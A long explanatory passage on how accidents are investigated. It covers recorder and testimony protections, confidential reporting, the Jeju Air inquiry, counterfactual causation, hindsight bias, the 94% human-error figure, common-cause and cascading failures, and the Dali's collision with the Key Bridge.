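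Another choice is whether to give recorders backup power. Both recorders on a Jeju Air 737 that crashed in South Korea in December 2024 stopped about four minutes before the impact, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). Investigators therefore have no recording of the minutes in which the crew prepared to land without wheels. The United States has required ten minutes of backup power for voice recorders on newly built airliners since 2010, but the Jeju aeroplane was built in 2009.

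### Protecting what people say

Pilots accept cockpit voice recorders partly because the law limits who may listen to the recordings. Annex 13 bars the investigating country from releasing certain records for purposes other than accident investigation, including cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical information and draft reports. The country may release them only if a competent authority, in many countries a court, decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations.

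Countries protect evidence differently. In the United States, the NTSB cannot publish cockpit audio, though it can release a transcript of the relevant parts. Lawyers can't use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, and its investigators may testify only about facts. Yet the NTSB puts transcripts of many witness interviews in its public docket, while British investigators normally keep such statements confidential.

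None of these rules makes the underlying facts secret. If a mechanic tells a safety investigator that he skipped a check on a bolt, the police may not get his statement, but they can question him themselves, examine the bolt and read the maintenance log.

### Confidential reporting

Investigators want to hear about mistakes before they cause an accident. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood what a controller had cleared them to do, and the plane hit a mountain, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

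The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year, NASA, which has no power over them, took over the scheme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened and gives a name and telephone number on a separate strip. NASA's analysts may call back with questions. They then remove identifying details from the report and return the strip, date-stamped as proof that the person reported. NASA has received more than two million reports and publishes many of them, without names, in a database.

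In return, the FAA waives the penalty for a violation, though it may still record the violation. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, such as straying into the wrong airspace. The person must have reported within ten days and have no other violation on record in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names attached.

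### Does protection make people candid?

The argument for keeping blame out of an investigation has five steps:

1. People involved in an accident know things that investigators can't learn any other way.
2. They can keep those things to themselves.
3. They will do so if they expect the truth to cost them a job, a licence or their freedom.
4. A believable promise of protection makes them talk.
5. What investigators learn this way prevents more harm than punishment would have.

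Accidents differ in how much only the people involved know. A recorder shows that a pilot pulled a lever, but not what he thought it would do. A mechanic may be the only person who knows that the night shift always skips a certain inspection because the lamp is broken. Investigators can subpoena him, but he can easily withhold this by saying he doesn't remember.

The best evidence that fear of punishment keeps people from reporting mistakes comes from Denmark. In 2001 Danish law made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and gave them immunity for most mistakes they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year, so controllers had almost certainly been leaving many mistakes unreported. But the law also punished people who failed to report, so immunity can't explain the whole increase.

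A promise of protection only works if the person making it can keep it. NASA can keep names from the FAA because it destroys its record of them. An accident investigator can't guarantee that a court will honor such a promise, and a well-advised witness knows this. But witnesses talk to the NTSB even though it may publish their interviews. Either secrecy matters less than its defenders think or those witnesses are holding something back, and nobody has a good way to tell which.

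There is little direct evidence that candour prevents more harm than punishment does. The claim is plausible for honest mistakes, because fear of prison doesn't help someone who doesn't know he is misreading a chart. It is less plausible for a manager who knowingly postpones a repair to save money, since he can weigh the risk of punishment in advance. This is a good reason for the American and Danish schemes to exclude deliberate violations.

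### Three objections

Victims' families often object that they need somebody to answer for the deaths, and that a report without blame feels like an evasion. A safety investigation doesn't prevent a prosecution, so in principle they can have both an explanation and a trial. But the police often lack the technical knowledge to proceed alone and wait for the safety report, so families get neither if it is late.

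Another objection is that courts can obtain the material anyway, and sometimes they do. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered the Transportation Safety Board to give the cockpit recording of a 2015 Air Canada crash at Halifax to the parties in a passengers' lawsuit, under conditions of confidentiality. In Britain, after a vintage jet crashed onto a road at the Shoreham air show and killed 11 people, the High Court ruled in 2016 that the police could have film from cameras in the cockpit but not what the pilot had told the safety investigators.

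The British distinction between recordings and testimony makes sense. The pilot's account depended on his willingness to give it, while the cameras would have recorded the flight whether or not he trusted anyone. Recordings deserve some protection for privacy, but the argument that protection encourages candour applies mainly to testimony.

Protecting evidence can also shield companies. A mechanic risks his livelihood when he speaks to investigators, whereas an airline has a legal department and must hand over its records anyway. Rules that keep an investigator's report out of court also help manufacturers, because lawyers for victims' families must pay their own experts to establish what the report already explains. The NTSB reduces this problem by publishing its factual reports, which lawyers can use. The case for confidentiality is stronger for a company's voluntary reports of minor problems,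 which it could otherwise keep to itself, than for its records of a fatal accident.

### The Jeju Air inquiry

The Jeju Air crash in South Korea led to a dispute about almost all of these matters. On 29 December 2024 the Boeing landed at Muan airport with its wheels up, ran off the end of the runway and hit a concrete structure that held the localizer, a set of antennas that helps pilots line up with the runway. Of the 181 people aboard, 179 died. Both engines had struck birds, but many experts also blame the concrete for the number of deaths, because such supports should break easily when an aircraft hits them.

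The transport ministry was responsible for aviation safety and airport facilities. It also oversaw the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board (Lim, 2025, *One year after Jeju Air disaster, families still wait for answers*). Current and former officials of the ministry and its agencies took part in the board's work, according to Asiae's *Kim Wonyi*, and families called the inquiry a "self-investigation". Asiae's *Investigation of Muan Airport Disaster 'Excluding Ministry of Land Officials'* reports that within ten days of the crash, the board's chairman had resigned and the ministry had removed officials connected to the ministry from the investigation.

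By then the ministry had twice told journalists that the localizer complied with the rules. Police now say that officials knew it did not comply and left out the rule requiring a structure that breaks on impact. Financial News' *Police refer seven Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport officials* (2026) reports that police also found an internal document from about a week after the second statement. It proposed admitting the illegality "at an appropriate time" if nobody could justify the concrete. In August 2026 the police asked prosecutors to charge seven officials with falsifying documents. 임's *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치* (2026) reports that police found no message or recording of an order to omit the rule, and no sign that the minister was directly involved.

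In July 2025 the investigation board planned to announce that the pilots had shut down the less-damaged engine. Families objected that this blamed the crew and ignored the concrete structure the aircraft hit, and the board did not publish the update. It then missed its first-anniversary statement because parliament was about to replace its members, according to Oman Observer's *A year on, Jeju Air crash report delayed* (2025). The engine finding may well be correct, but the board was under the ministry responsible for the airport, and many families saw the finding as an attempt to protect the ministry. Their distrust was reasonable, but investigators who withhold a finding because relatives object have lost some control over publication, even if those relatives deserve sympathy.

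The board now belongs to the prime minister's office, which separates it from the transport ministry but not from the government of the day. Its new chairman, the aerospace professor Choi Ki-young, began a three-year term in July 2026, according to *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수* (정, 2026). He and eight of the ten other members are part-time.

Some of the distrust comes from failures in the recovery work rather than a lack of independence. More than a year after the crash, searchers found human remains that the first recovery teams had missed. The government said it would discipline 12 officials from bodies including the ministry and the investigation board, according to *정부 "12·29 여객기 참사 부실 수습 등 책임 있는 공직자 12명 문책"* (양, 2026). *Lee visits Jeju Air crash site, orders thorough reinvestigation* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that officials blamed a lack of manuals and poor supervision, and that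 President Lee Jae Myung asked them to consider handing the new search entirely to outside experts. A more independent board with the same shortcomings might also have missed the remains.

In late August 2026, twenty months after the crash, South Korea had still not officially established the cause or prosecuted anyone. Police had 74 people under investigation but were leaving the technical questions to the investigation board. On 30 October, after more suspected remains had been found in wreckage stored at Gimpo airport, the families declared the search over. Edaily's *제주항공 참사 재수색 마무리…김포공항 보관 잔해서도 유해 추정물 발견* (2026) reports that they said they would now campaign for the truth and for the punishment of those responsible.

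## What investigators mean by a cause

The engine shutdown and the concrete beyond the runway may both have been causes of the Jeju Air disaster. Investigators use several terms for a cause, and a hypothetical accident shows how the terms differ.

A forklift driver comes round a corner in a warehouse and sees a colleague walking in the forklift lane, because pallets are blocking the footpath. The driver brakes, but the forklift skids on a puddle and hits the colleague, breaking their leg. The forklift was going slightly faster than the warehouse rules allow. The puddle came from a leak in the roof. Staff had reported the leak three times, but nobody at the company had the job of deciding which reports were urgent.

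A **necessary condition** is something without which the accident would not have happened. The pallets were one, and so was the puddle, because the truck would have stopped a metre short on a dry floor.

A **contributing factor** made the accident or its harm more likely or more severe, even if the accident could have happened without it. Investigators may not be able to tell whether a slower truck would have stopped on the wet floor, but it would have hit the man less hard, so the truck's speed was a contributing factor.

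The **probable cause** is the formal statement that the NTSB adopts by vote. For this accident, one board might write "the company's failure to repair a leaking roof above a truck lane". Another might accept the same facts but put the driver's speed first.

A **root cause** is the underlying condition that people have to change to prevent a repetition. Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, quotes Steve Wallace, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, who defined it as "the thing that you have to change so it doesn't happen again". Mending a leaking roof gets rid of one puddle, but appointing someone to sort the fault reports would also help with the next leak or a broken lamp.

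### The counterfactual test

To find out whether a condition was necessary, investigators ask whether the accident would have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis gave this **counterfactual test** an exact form in 1973. In his version, the investigator imagines a situation in which the condition is absent and everything else is as close as possible to what really happened. If the accident doesn't happen in that situation, the condition was a necessary causal factor. To test the puddle, she imagines a dry floor but keeps the truck, the driver, the speed and the way the warehouse was run the same.

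The test fails when two causes were each sufficient. Suppose the truck had also leaked oil onto the same patch of floor, and the oil alone would have made it skid just as badly. Removing only the water or only the oil would not have prevented the skid, so neither passes the test. The building's owner and the truck's manufacturer can then each say, correctly, that the accident would have happened without their own failure. Investigators can avoid this problem by imagining the case with both causes removed, and they should recommend fixing both.

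The test also counts as causes some conditions that are too general to be useful. The truck would not have hit anyone if the company had never opened a warehouse, but knowing this doesn't help anyone prevent the next accident. Ladkin (1996), a computer scientist who works on accident analysis, gives the example of a pilot who pushes the throttle levers forward. The push causes the levers to move. They would not have moved if the pilot's lunch had fallen into the groove and jammed them, but we treat the clear groove as a background condition. People usually treat whatever is normal as background, which can mislead them. If the puddle has been there all winter, the people who work around it may not think to mention it.

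Even a well-chosen question can be hard to answer, because it concerns something that didn't happen. An engineer can calculate a braking distance on a dry floor, but nobody can fly Flight 447 again with a better-trained crew. Researchers can, however, rerun an AI model from a recorded situation with one detail changed.

### Why-Because Analysis

Ladkin made the test into a procedure called Why-Because Analysis. According to RVS, his research group at Bielefeld University, people use it mainly for air, rail and sea accidents. Applied to the warehouse, it goes roughly like this:

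1. Collect the facts and state exactly which event was the accident. Here, the truck hit the man.
2. List the immediate causal factors and apply the counterfactual test to each. The man was in the lane, and the truck did not stop in time.
3. Repeat the step for each factor. The truck did not stop because the floor was wet, and the floor was wet because the roof leaked.
4. Draw each factor as a box, with an arrow to whatever it helped to cause.
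5. Look for gaps by asking whether the listed factors, taken together, were enough to produce the event.

The last step can reveal something nobody had thought of. A man in the lane of a truck that can't stop could still avoid a collision by stepping aside. The analysts therefore have to find out why he didn't, and may learn that he was wearing ear protectors and had his back to the truck.

Official reports can have such gaps too. In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine during take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer used a simple formal method to check the official statement of probable cause and found an omission. The body of the report included the missing information, but its absence from the statement affected public discussion of the accident.

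A critic can point to the particular arrow he disputes in a Why-Because graph, which is harder to do with prose. But the analysts still have to judge each counterfactual, and the graph doesn't show which cause to fix. *Why-Because Analysis of the Glenbrook, NSW Rail Accident* (Ladkin, 2005) applies the method to a collision between two passenger trains near Sydney and compares the result with an AcciMap, another kind of causal diagram.

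### Where to stop

Every cause has causes of its own. The roof leaked because the company had postponed repairs, perhaps because its rent had gone up. An investigator could trace the puddle back to the city's property market and still have no logical reason to stop there.

The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen argues in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that investigators stop looking for earlier causes for practical reasons. They stop when the evidence runs out, when they reach something familiar that seems to explain the accident, or when they reach something they know how to fix. Where they stop also depends on their purpose. A prosecutor can stop at a person who broke a rule, but a safety investigator needs to reach something that a company or regulator can change.

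It is tempting to stop at somebody's mistake because carelessness is familiar, retraining looks like an obvious remedy, and there may be no record of what the person was thinking. According to Wallace, NTSB investigators have a saying that finding the human error is the beginning of the investigation. Homendy goes further and says that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". This is good advice against stopping at the error, but it is wrong if taken literally, because an error can pass the counterfactual test and still have causes of its own.

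The NTSB followed that advice after SpaceShipTwo, an experimental spaceplane, broke up during a test flight in 2014. The co-pilot had unlocked part of the tail too early, but the NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of the builder, Scaled Composites, to consider and guard against a single human error that could be catastrophic.

If a root cause is whatever someone has to change, different people can reasonably name different root causes. The warehouse company can appoint someone to sort reports, while a regulator could require a barrier between footpaths and truck lanes in every warehouse. An investigator who writes only for the company may never consider what the regulator could require.

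In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) conclude that the causes investigators find reflect the accident model behind their manual, meaning its assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors are important. They compared eight investigation manuals. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several sequences of events and weaknesses combine to produce the accident, and the factors covered were generally people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers also conclude that each cause found tends to become a specific problem to fix. If a manual covers training but not maintenance budgets, the warehouse inquiry will probably recommend a driving course.

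The study compared manuals but did not give two teams different manuals for the same accident, so it doesn't show how much a good investigator would find regardless of the manual. The Finnish road teams' conclusions seemed to vary with whether a psychologist was present, which suggests that the effect is real. Lundberg (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, adds that the causes investigators identify only partly determine what they recommend.

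### Hindsight

An investigator knows how events turned out, which the people involved did not know at the time. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments on how knowing an outcome affects judgment, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

In the first, Israeli students read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told the outcome. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of those groups received false information. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told the British had won gave it 57.2%. Telling students that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21.3%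 to 38.4%.

Fischhoff used four events and ran six versions of this experiment. In all 24 comparisons, the students who believed that an outcome had happened considered it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their belief about the outcome also affected which facts they considered important. The description mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

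The other two experiments are closer to the work of an investigator, who knows the outcome but has to judge what a pilot should have expected without knowing it. In one, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they still overrated it by 9.2 points on average. In the other, he asked another 94 to guess how uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than students who didn't know it.

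Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was Chen and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), which repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large effect. After one of the failures, in 2025, the researchers suggested that the original is hard to replicate. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that other studies have found the bias in many experimental and real settings. The bias is probably real, but its size in any particular investigation is uncertain.

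According to the same review, warning people about hindsight has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. A manual's warning to investigators is therefore unlikely to help much. For each important decision, investigators can instead use recordings, logs and interviews to establish what the person could see and hear, in the order it arrived. They should include signals that turned out to be irrelevant, and ask why the action made sense at the time. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses how knowing the outcome influences what people call an error.

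The three ignored reports in the warehouse look damning after a man has broken his leg, but they would not have stood out if the manager had received 200 reports that month, 30 of them about leaks that never hurt anyone. The investigator can then ask why the company had no way to pick them out. On Flight 447, investigators knew from the recorder that the aeroplane was still stalled when the alarm fell silent, while the pilots had only the silence and some confusing instruments to go on.

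### Do drivers cause 94% of road crashes?

For years American officials and carmakers repeated that human error causes 94% of crashes. The number comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. From 2005 to 2007 its researchers monitored emergency radio calls, drove to crashes and interviewed the people involved before the police cleared the scene. According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), they treated each crash as a simplified chain of events. They identified the event that made the crash unavoidable and then the immediate reason for that event, which they called the "critical reason".

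Researchers normally assigned only one critical reason to each crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) attributes that reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2%, and the road or weather in 2%, with the rest unknown. These figures are based on 5,470 crashes weighted to represent about 2.2 million. The memo says the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

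A case in the 2008 report shows why this warning is important. A pickup driver lost control while overtaking in the rain on rear tyres with less than a millimetre of tread. The researchers chose a driver error, going too fast for heavy rain, as the critical reason. They listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, without judging whether either had contributed. In another case, a driver went past a stop sign completely covered by leaves, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the road.

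The *Tri-level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents*, an American study published in 1979, let investigators name several causes for each crash. A multidisciplinary team examined 420 crashes in Indiana in depth and found a probable human cause in 92.6%, an environmental cause in 33.8% and a vehicle cause in 12.6%. These add up to 139% because many crashes had more than one kind of cause. The human share is almost the same as in the later survey, but the environmental share is far higher than that survey's 2%. Cars and roads changed between the two studies, but much of the difference probably comes from the later survey's rule of one reason per crash.

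Public accounts soon left out the memo's warning. In January 2016 NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, said that a "human mistake" was the critical factor in 94% of fatal crashes, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016). But the researchers had not chosen crashes for being fatal. Their criteria included an emergency medical response and a car that needed towing. A Maine resident later cited the figures to state legislators when arguing against vehicle safety inspections. NHTSA's researchers, though, had inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily miss internal faults. They had also classed the truck with the worn tyres under driver error.

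In January 2022 Homendy told the Associated Press that NHTSA's use of the number was "dangerous", and that it relieved everyone else of responsibility and helped people accept nearly 40,000 deaths a year as a normal risk (TTNews, *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). In an interview with Streetsblog, *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she added that companies developing automated vehicles were using it to argue that their cars would solve the problem. She wanted planners, engineers and regulators, as well as drivers, to answer for their decisions. NHTSA removed the figure within days. Homendy's own agency, the NTSB, had used similar language not long before. In Senate testimony citing the road deaths of 2018, it said that the large majority could be "directly linked to human error".

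Homendy can be right even if the NTSB's testimony and the 94% are both true. If those drivers had done better, most of the crashes would probably not have happened. But it doesn't follow that better roads and cars could prevent only the other 6%. In the warehouse, the company could have prevented the accident either by moving the pallets or by mending the roof. Because different measures can prevent the same accident, the shares of accidents they could prevent can add up to more than 100%, unlike shares of blame.

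### One probable cause or many

The law requires the NTSB to determine a probable cause. The best argument for doing so is that people act on a short, clear statement. In 2022 an Amtrak train derailed at Mendon, Missouri, after hitting a dump truck on a level crossing. The board blamed the design of the crossing, which made it hard for drivers to see trains and for heavy trucks to stop. Homendy says this finding enabled the governor to deal with that crossing and 49 others. Voting on a cause also forces board members to decide what mattered most. If they only listed 30 factors, each organisation involved could blame the factors that others were responsible for.

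Critics reply that accidents in complex systems rarely have one cause, and that readers remember only the cause they are given. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a report on applying aviation's methods to cybersecurity, recommends looking for contributing factors because highly reliable systems seldom fail for a single reason. Lebow and colleagues also recommended that the NTSB expand its statement of causation.

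After a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill on Guam in 1997, the NTSB's probable cause was that the captain had briefed and flown the approach badly and the other two crew members had failed to check him. The board also listed contributing factors, including the captain's fatigue, the airline's training, and the FAA's decision to restrict a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, by the consultancy Aerossurance, discusses a typical complaint: some people in an online discussion objected that the probable cause blamed the crew without explaining the accident. The critics have a point despite the list of contributing factors, because the sentence people quote is the one about the crew.

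A list doesn't solve this by itself, since it can also be mostly about the crew, as the BEA's list of events for Flight 447 was. The choice of causes seems to matter more than the number. After the SpaceShipTwo accident, the NTSB directed attention to the company's design decisions in one sentence. For the warehouse, "the driver's excessive speed" would be just as short, but it would leave the hole in the roof unrepaired.

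## How one failure leads to the next

How unlikely it is for several barriers to fail on the same day depends on how the failures are connected. Suppose a hospital has three backup diesel generators, each able to supply the whole building, and one night none of them works.

Suppose all three of a hospital's generators fail. If one has a flat battery, another a clogged filter and the third a broken belt, and these faults are unrelated, the failures are **independent** and happened together by chance. If all three generators draw fuel from the same contaminated tank, the hospital has had a **common-cause failure**, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness. If one generator catches fire and the fire spreads to the others, the result is a **cascading failure**, in which one failure causes the next or makes it more likely.

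Each needs a different remedy. A fourth generator protects well against coincidence but is useless against bad fuel if it uses the same tank. A separate tank solves the fuel problem, and a fireproof wall stops the fire from spreading. An investigator can't tell which remedy the hospital needs until she knows how the three generators failed and in what order.

### The arithmetic of shared weaknesses

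Suppose each generator fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

The **beta-factor model**, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s, allows for shared causes. Beta (β) is the share of each component's failures that come from something that disables all of them at once. If each of three generators fails with probability q, then

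P(all three fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the independent part is about 0.0000007. All three generators therefore fail together about 1 time in 1,000, a thousand times the rate given by the simple multiplication.

Almost all the risk now comes from the shared part, so adding a fourth generator with the same weakness would barely reduce it. Reducing β from 10% to 1% would make a total failure about ten times rarer. With β at 10%, if an engineer finds one generator dead, the chance that both of the others are dead too is about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 10,000 if failures were independent.

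In 1983 a three-engine Eastern Air Lines jet leaked oil from every engine on a flight from Miami, because mechanics had fitted the same part to each engine without its rubber seals. When all the oil gauges fell to zero, the crew at first suspected the gauges, since three separate leaks seemed almost impossible. They restarted one engine and landed safely. Their reasoning would have been right if the engines had failed independently, but the same maintenance team had worked on all three.

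β is hard to estimate because total failures are rare. Engineers usually have little data and rely on judgement or on figures from similar equipment. The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every component, but bad fuel may stop two generators and not the third. Still, a rough guess at β is much better than assuming it is zero, especially when the components are identical, as they are when a company runs many copies of one AI model.

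### How far a cascade spreads

For cascades, a simple starting point is the **branching process**, which epidemiologists also use for infections. Each failure triggers r further failures on average, each of those triggers r more, and so on. The expected total, including the initial failure, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1

If each failure directly causes r further failures on average, the expected total from one initial failure, including itself, is 2 at r = 0.5, 10 at r = 0.9 and 20 at r = 0.95. When r is close to 1, limiting the spread can therefore reduce the total more than preventing initial failures does. At r = 0.9, halving the number of initial failures halves the total, whereas halving r cuts the expected total per initial failure from 10 to fewer than 2.

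At r = 1 the formula breaks down because the sum has no limit. Above 1, a cascade can run away, though it may also die out early by chance. If the number of new failures follows a Poisson distribution and r is 1.2, about 31% of cascades run away. With r = 0.9, about 41% of initial failures trigger nothing, and a few very large cascades account for much of the average size. A company could watch several faults die out and wrongly conclude that faults don't spread in its system.

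The model keeps r fixed, but r can change during a cascade. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines and brings them closer to their limits. Ian Dobson, an engineer who has fitted branching models to records of line outages, found that r tends to rise after the first failures. In other systems r falls, because little is left to break or because people have had time to intervene. The model also can't represent two faults that are dangerous only in combination. And it counts a failed lamp and a failed engine as one failure each, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm a cascade will do.

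### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are built into the system, not that they are frequent. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed.

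Perrow classified systems by two properties. **Complex interactions** are those that designers did not plan and operators can't readily see or understand. **Tight coupling** means that parts affect one another quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can take a few days to sort out a mistake with exams. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them.

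Perrow thought the usual remedies would not solve this. Extra safety devices add parts, which create new interactions. Better management cannot meet both of the system's requirements, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow strict procedures immediately. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and restrict some other technologies, including shipping.

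Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations with dangerous technology have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and became known as the high-reliability school. They found that these organisations escape Perrow's contradiction by changing how they work to suit the situation. A carrier is strictly hierarchical in routine matters, but when aircraft are landing, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop the operation. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes.

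However, these researchers chose organisations with good records, so it is hard to know whether badly run ones do the same things. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American military's handling of nuclear weapons. It had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found a series of dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the wrong alarm to ring, which sent pilots to nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. Sagan considered this better evidence for Perrow's theory, although the officer's intervention is some evidence against it.

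Both theories are hard to refute, because Perrow's supporters can say of any safe system that its accident hasn't happened yet, and the high-reliability school can say of any accident that the organisation had stopped being reliable. A fair test of Perrow's theory would grade systems for complexity and coupling before anyone knew their accident records, then check whether the systems with higher grades had more accidents even when well managed. Frederick Wolf did something close to this in 2001 and found that more complex American oil refineries released more hazardous substances, though they also have more equipment that can leak. The best evidence for the high-reliability school would be organisations that run the same technology differently and have very different accident rates. Commercial aviation gives the school some support, because fatal accidents per flight have fallen enormously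 while aircraft have become more complex.

### The Dali and the Key Bridge

At about 1:30 a.m. on 26 March 2024, the 300-metre container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six road workers died. The ship's generators fed a high-voltage network, and either of two transformers could supply power from it to a low-voltage network for the lights, pumps and most other equipment. The times below come from the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

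| Minutes and seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:09 | Low-voltage power fails about 980 metres from the bridge, and the steering stops working |
| 4:01 | The main engine shuts down |
| 3:11 | The electrician restores low-voltage power by hand, and two steering pumps come back |
| 3:10 | The senior pilot telephones to have the bridge closed |
| 2:59 | The emergency generator connects and powers a third steering pump |
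| 2:05 | Second blackout, on both networks |
| 1:33 | The electrician restores low-voltage power again |
| 1:16 | The duty officer orders police to close the bridge |
| 0:48 | Police stop the traffic |
| 0:00 | The ship hits the pier, which collapses 13 seconds later |

### Finding the wire

The ship's monitoring system had recorded no alarm that explained the first blackout, so investigators tried to reproduce it. On 1 April, while the Dali was still trapped in the wreckage, they and engineers from the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, tried to set up the electrical system as it had been on the night of the accident, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025). The circuit breaker between the high-voltage network and the transformer would not close. They got it to work on 10 April and left it on, and two days later the power failed without warning.

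The engineers connected measuring instruments on 24 April, and the power failed again on 29 April. The measurements suggested a fault between the generators and the transformer, so Hyundai's engineers tested the breaker's control wires one at a time and found a loose one. The ship had thousands of such connections. In the NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025), Homendy compared the search to "hunting for a loose rivet on the Eiffel Tower".

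Investigators then deliberately pulled the wire out, and the low-voltage power failed at once. In the NTSB laboratory, engineers found marks at the wire's tip where electricity had jumped across a gap. They also tried the wire in an unused terminal block of the same model and could not push it all the way in, although the neighbouring wire went in fully. They could not establish whether the loose wire had slipped back before the blackout or at that moment. Still, evidence of a first cause is rarely much stronger than an intermittent fault that investigators can reproduce, together with physical damage that matches it.

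Hyundai had built the switchboard and was a party to the investigation, so its engineers found the evidence of their own company's mistake. The party system worked well here because everyone saw the same evidence.

### Which barriers could have stopped it

Each wire ended in a metal tip with a plastic collar, and carried a printed sleeve showing where the wire belonged. On the wire that came loose, the sleeve covered the whole collar and made the end too thick for its socket. The tip rested against the closed clamp inside and conducted current until something moved it. A clear instruction at the shipyard could have prevented this, and the NTSB has asked Hyundai to write one. It has also asked WAGO, which makes the terminal block, to warn its customers.

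Inspection was the next barrier. The crew had completed a six-monthly switchboard inspection three days before the accident, but their instructions did not cover how to check wires like this one. Testing thousands of connections by hand would take very long and might loosen some of them. An infrared camera can show where a poor contact is heating up, and the NTSB thinks one might have revealed the fault.

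The loose wire had also been harmless for at least seven months, because the ship had been using its other transformer. The crew switched transformers the day before the accident, after two blackouts in port. Switching passes the counterfactual test, since the loose wire could not have blacked out the ship while the other transformer was in use. But shipping companies commonly switch between transformers about twice a year, and there is no reason for them to stop.

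The wire carried a signal that held the breaker closed. When the contact broke, the breaker opened as if somebody had turned the switch to "open", so the monitoring system detected nothing abnormal. The second transformer could have taken over automatically in about ten seconds, but the crew had left the breakers in manual mode, which the company allowed. The electrician took 58 seconds to restore power by hand, which the NTSB considered timely.

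Automatic mode would have brought the steering pumps back much sooner, but it would not have kept the engine running. The cooling-water pumps had lost power, and the engine was set to shut down when the water pressure fell. It did so after eight seconds, about two seconds before the other transformer could have taken over.

The engine was set to shut down automatically to protect it from overheating. An earlier owner had wanted it to comply with the rules of a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships, and those rules required the shutdown. The next owner used another society's rules, and Hyundai changed the system so that the crew could cancel a shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds. With the lights out and many alarms sounding, the crew could not realistically have done so. Without the shutdown, the engine would have kept running slowly, at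 least until the second blackout. A captain about to hit a bridge would gladly risk damaging the engine to keep it running, but the system shut it down automatically.

The Dali's three steering pumps all stopped together because they normally drew power from the same low-voltage network. The emergency generator should have restored one of them within 45 seconds but took 70, probably because a switch was slow to register that an air damper had opened. The NTSB thinks the delay made little difference. Even with the pumps running, the rudder had limited effect because the propeller was no longer pushing water past it.

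The ship therefore lost both steering and propulsion in the first blackout. The same power supply also fed the ship's data recorder, which recorded no speeds or rudder positions for nearly a minute after the power failed.

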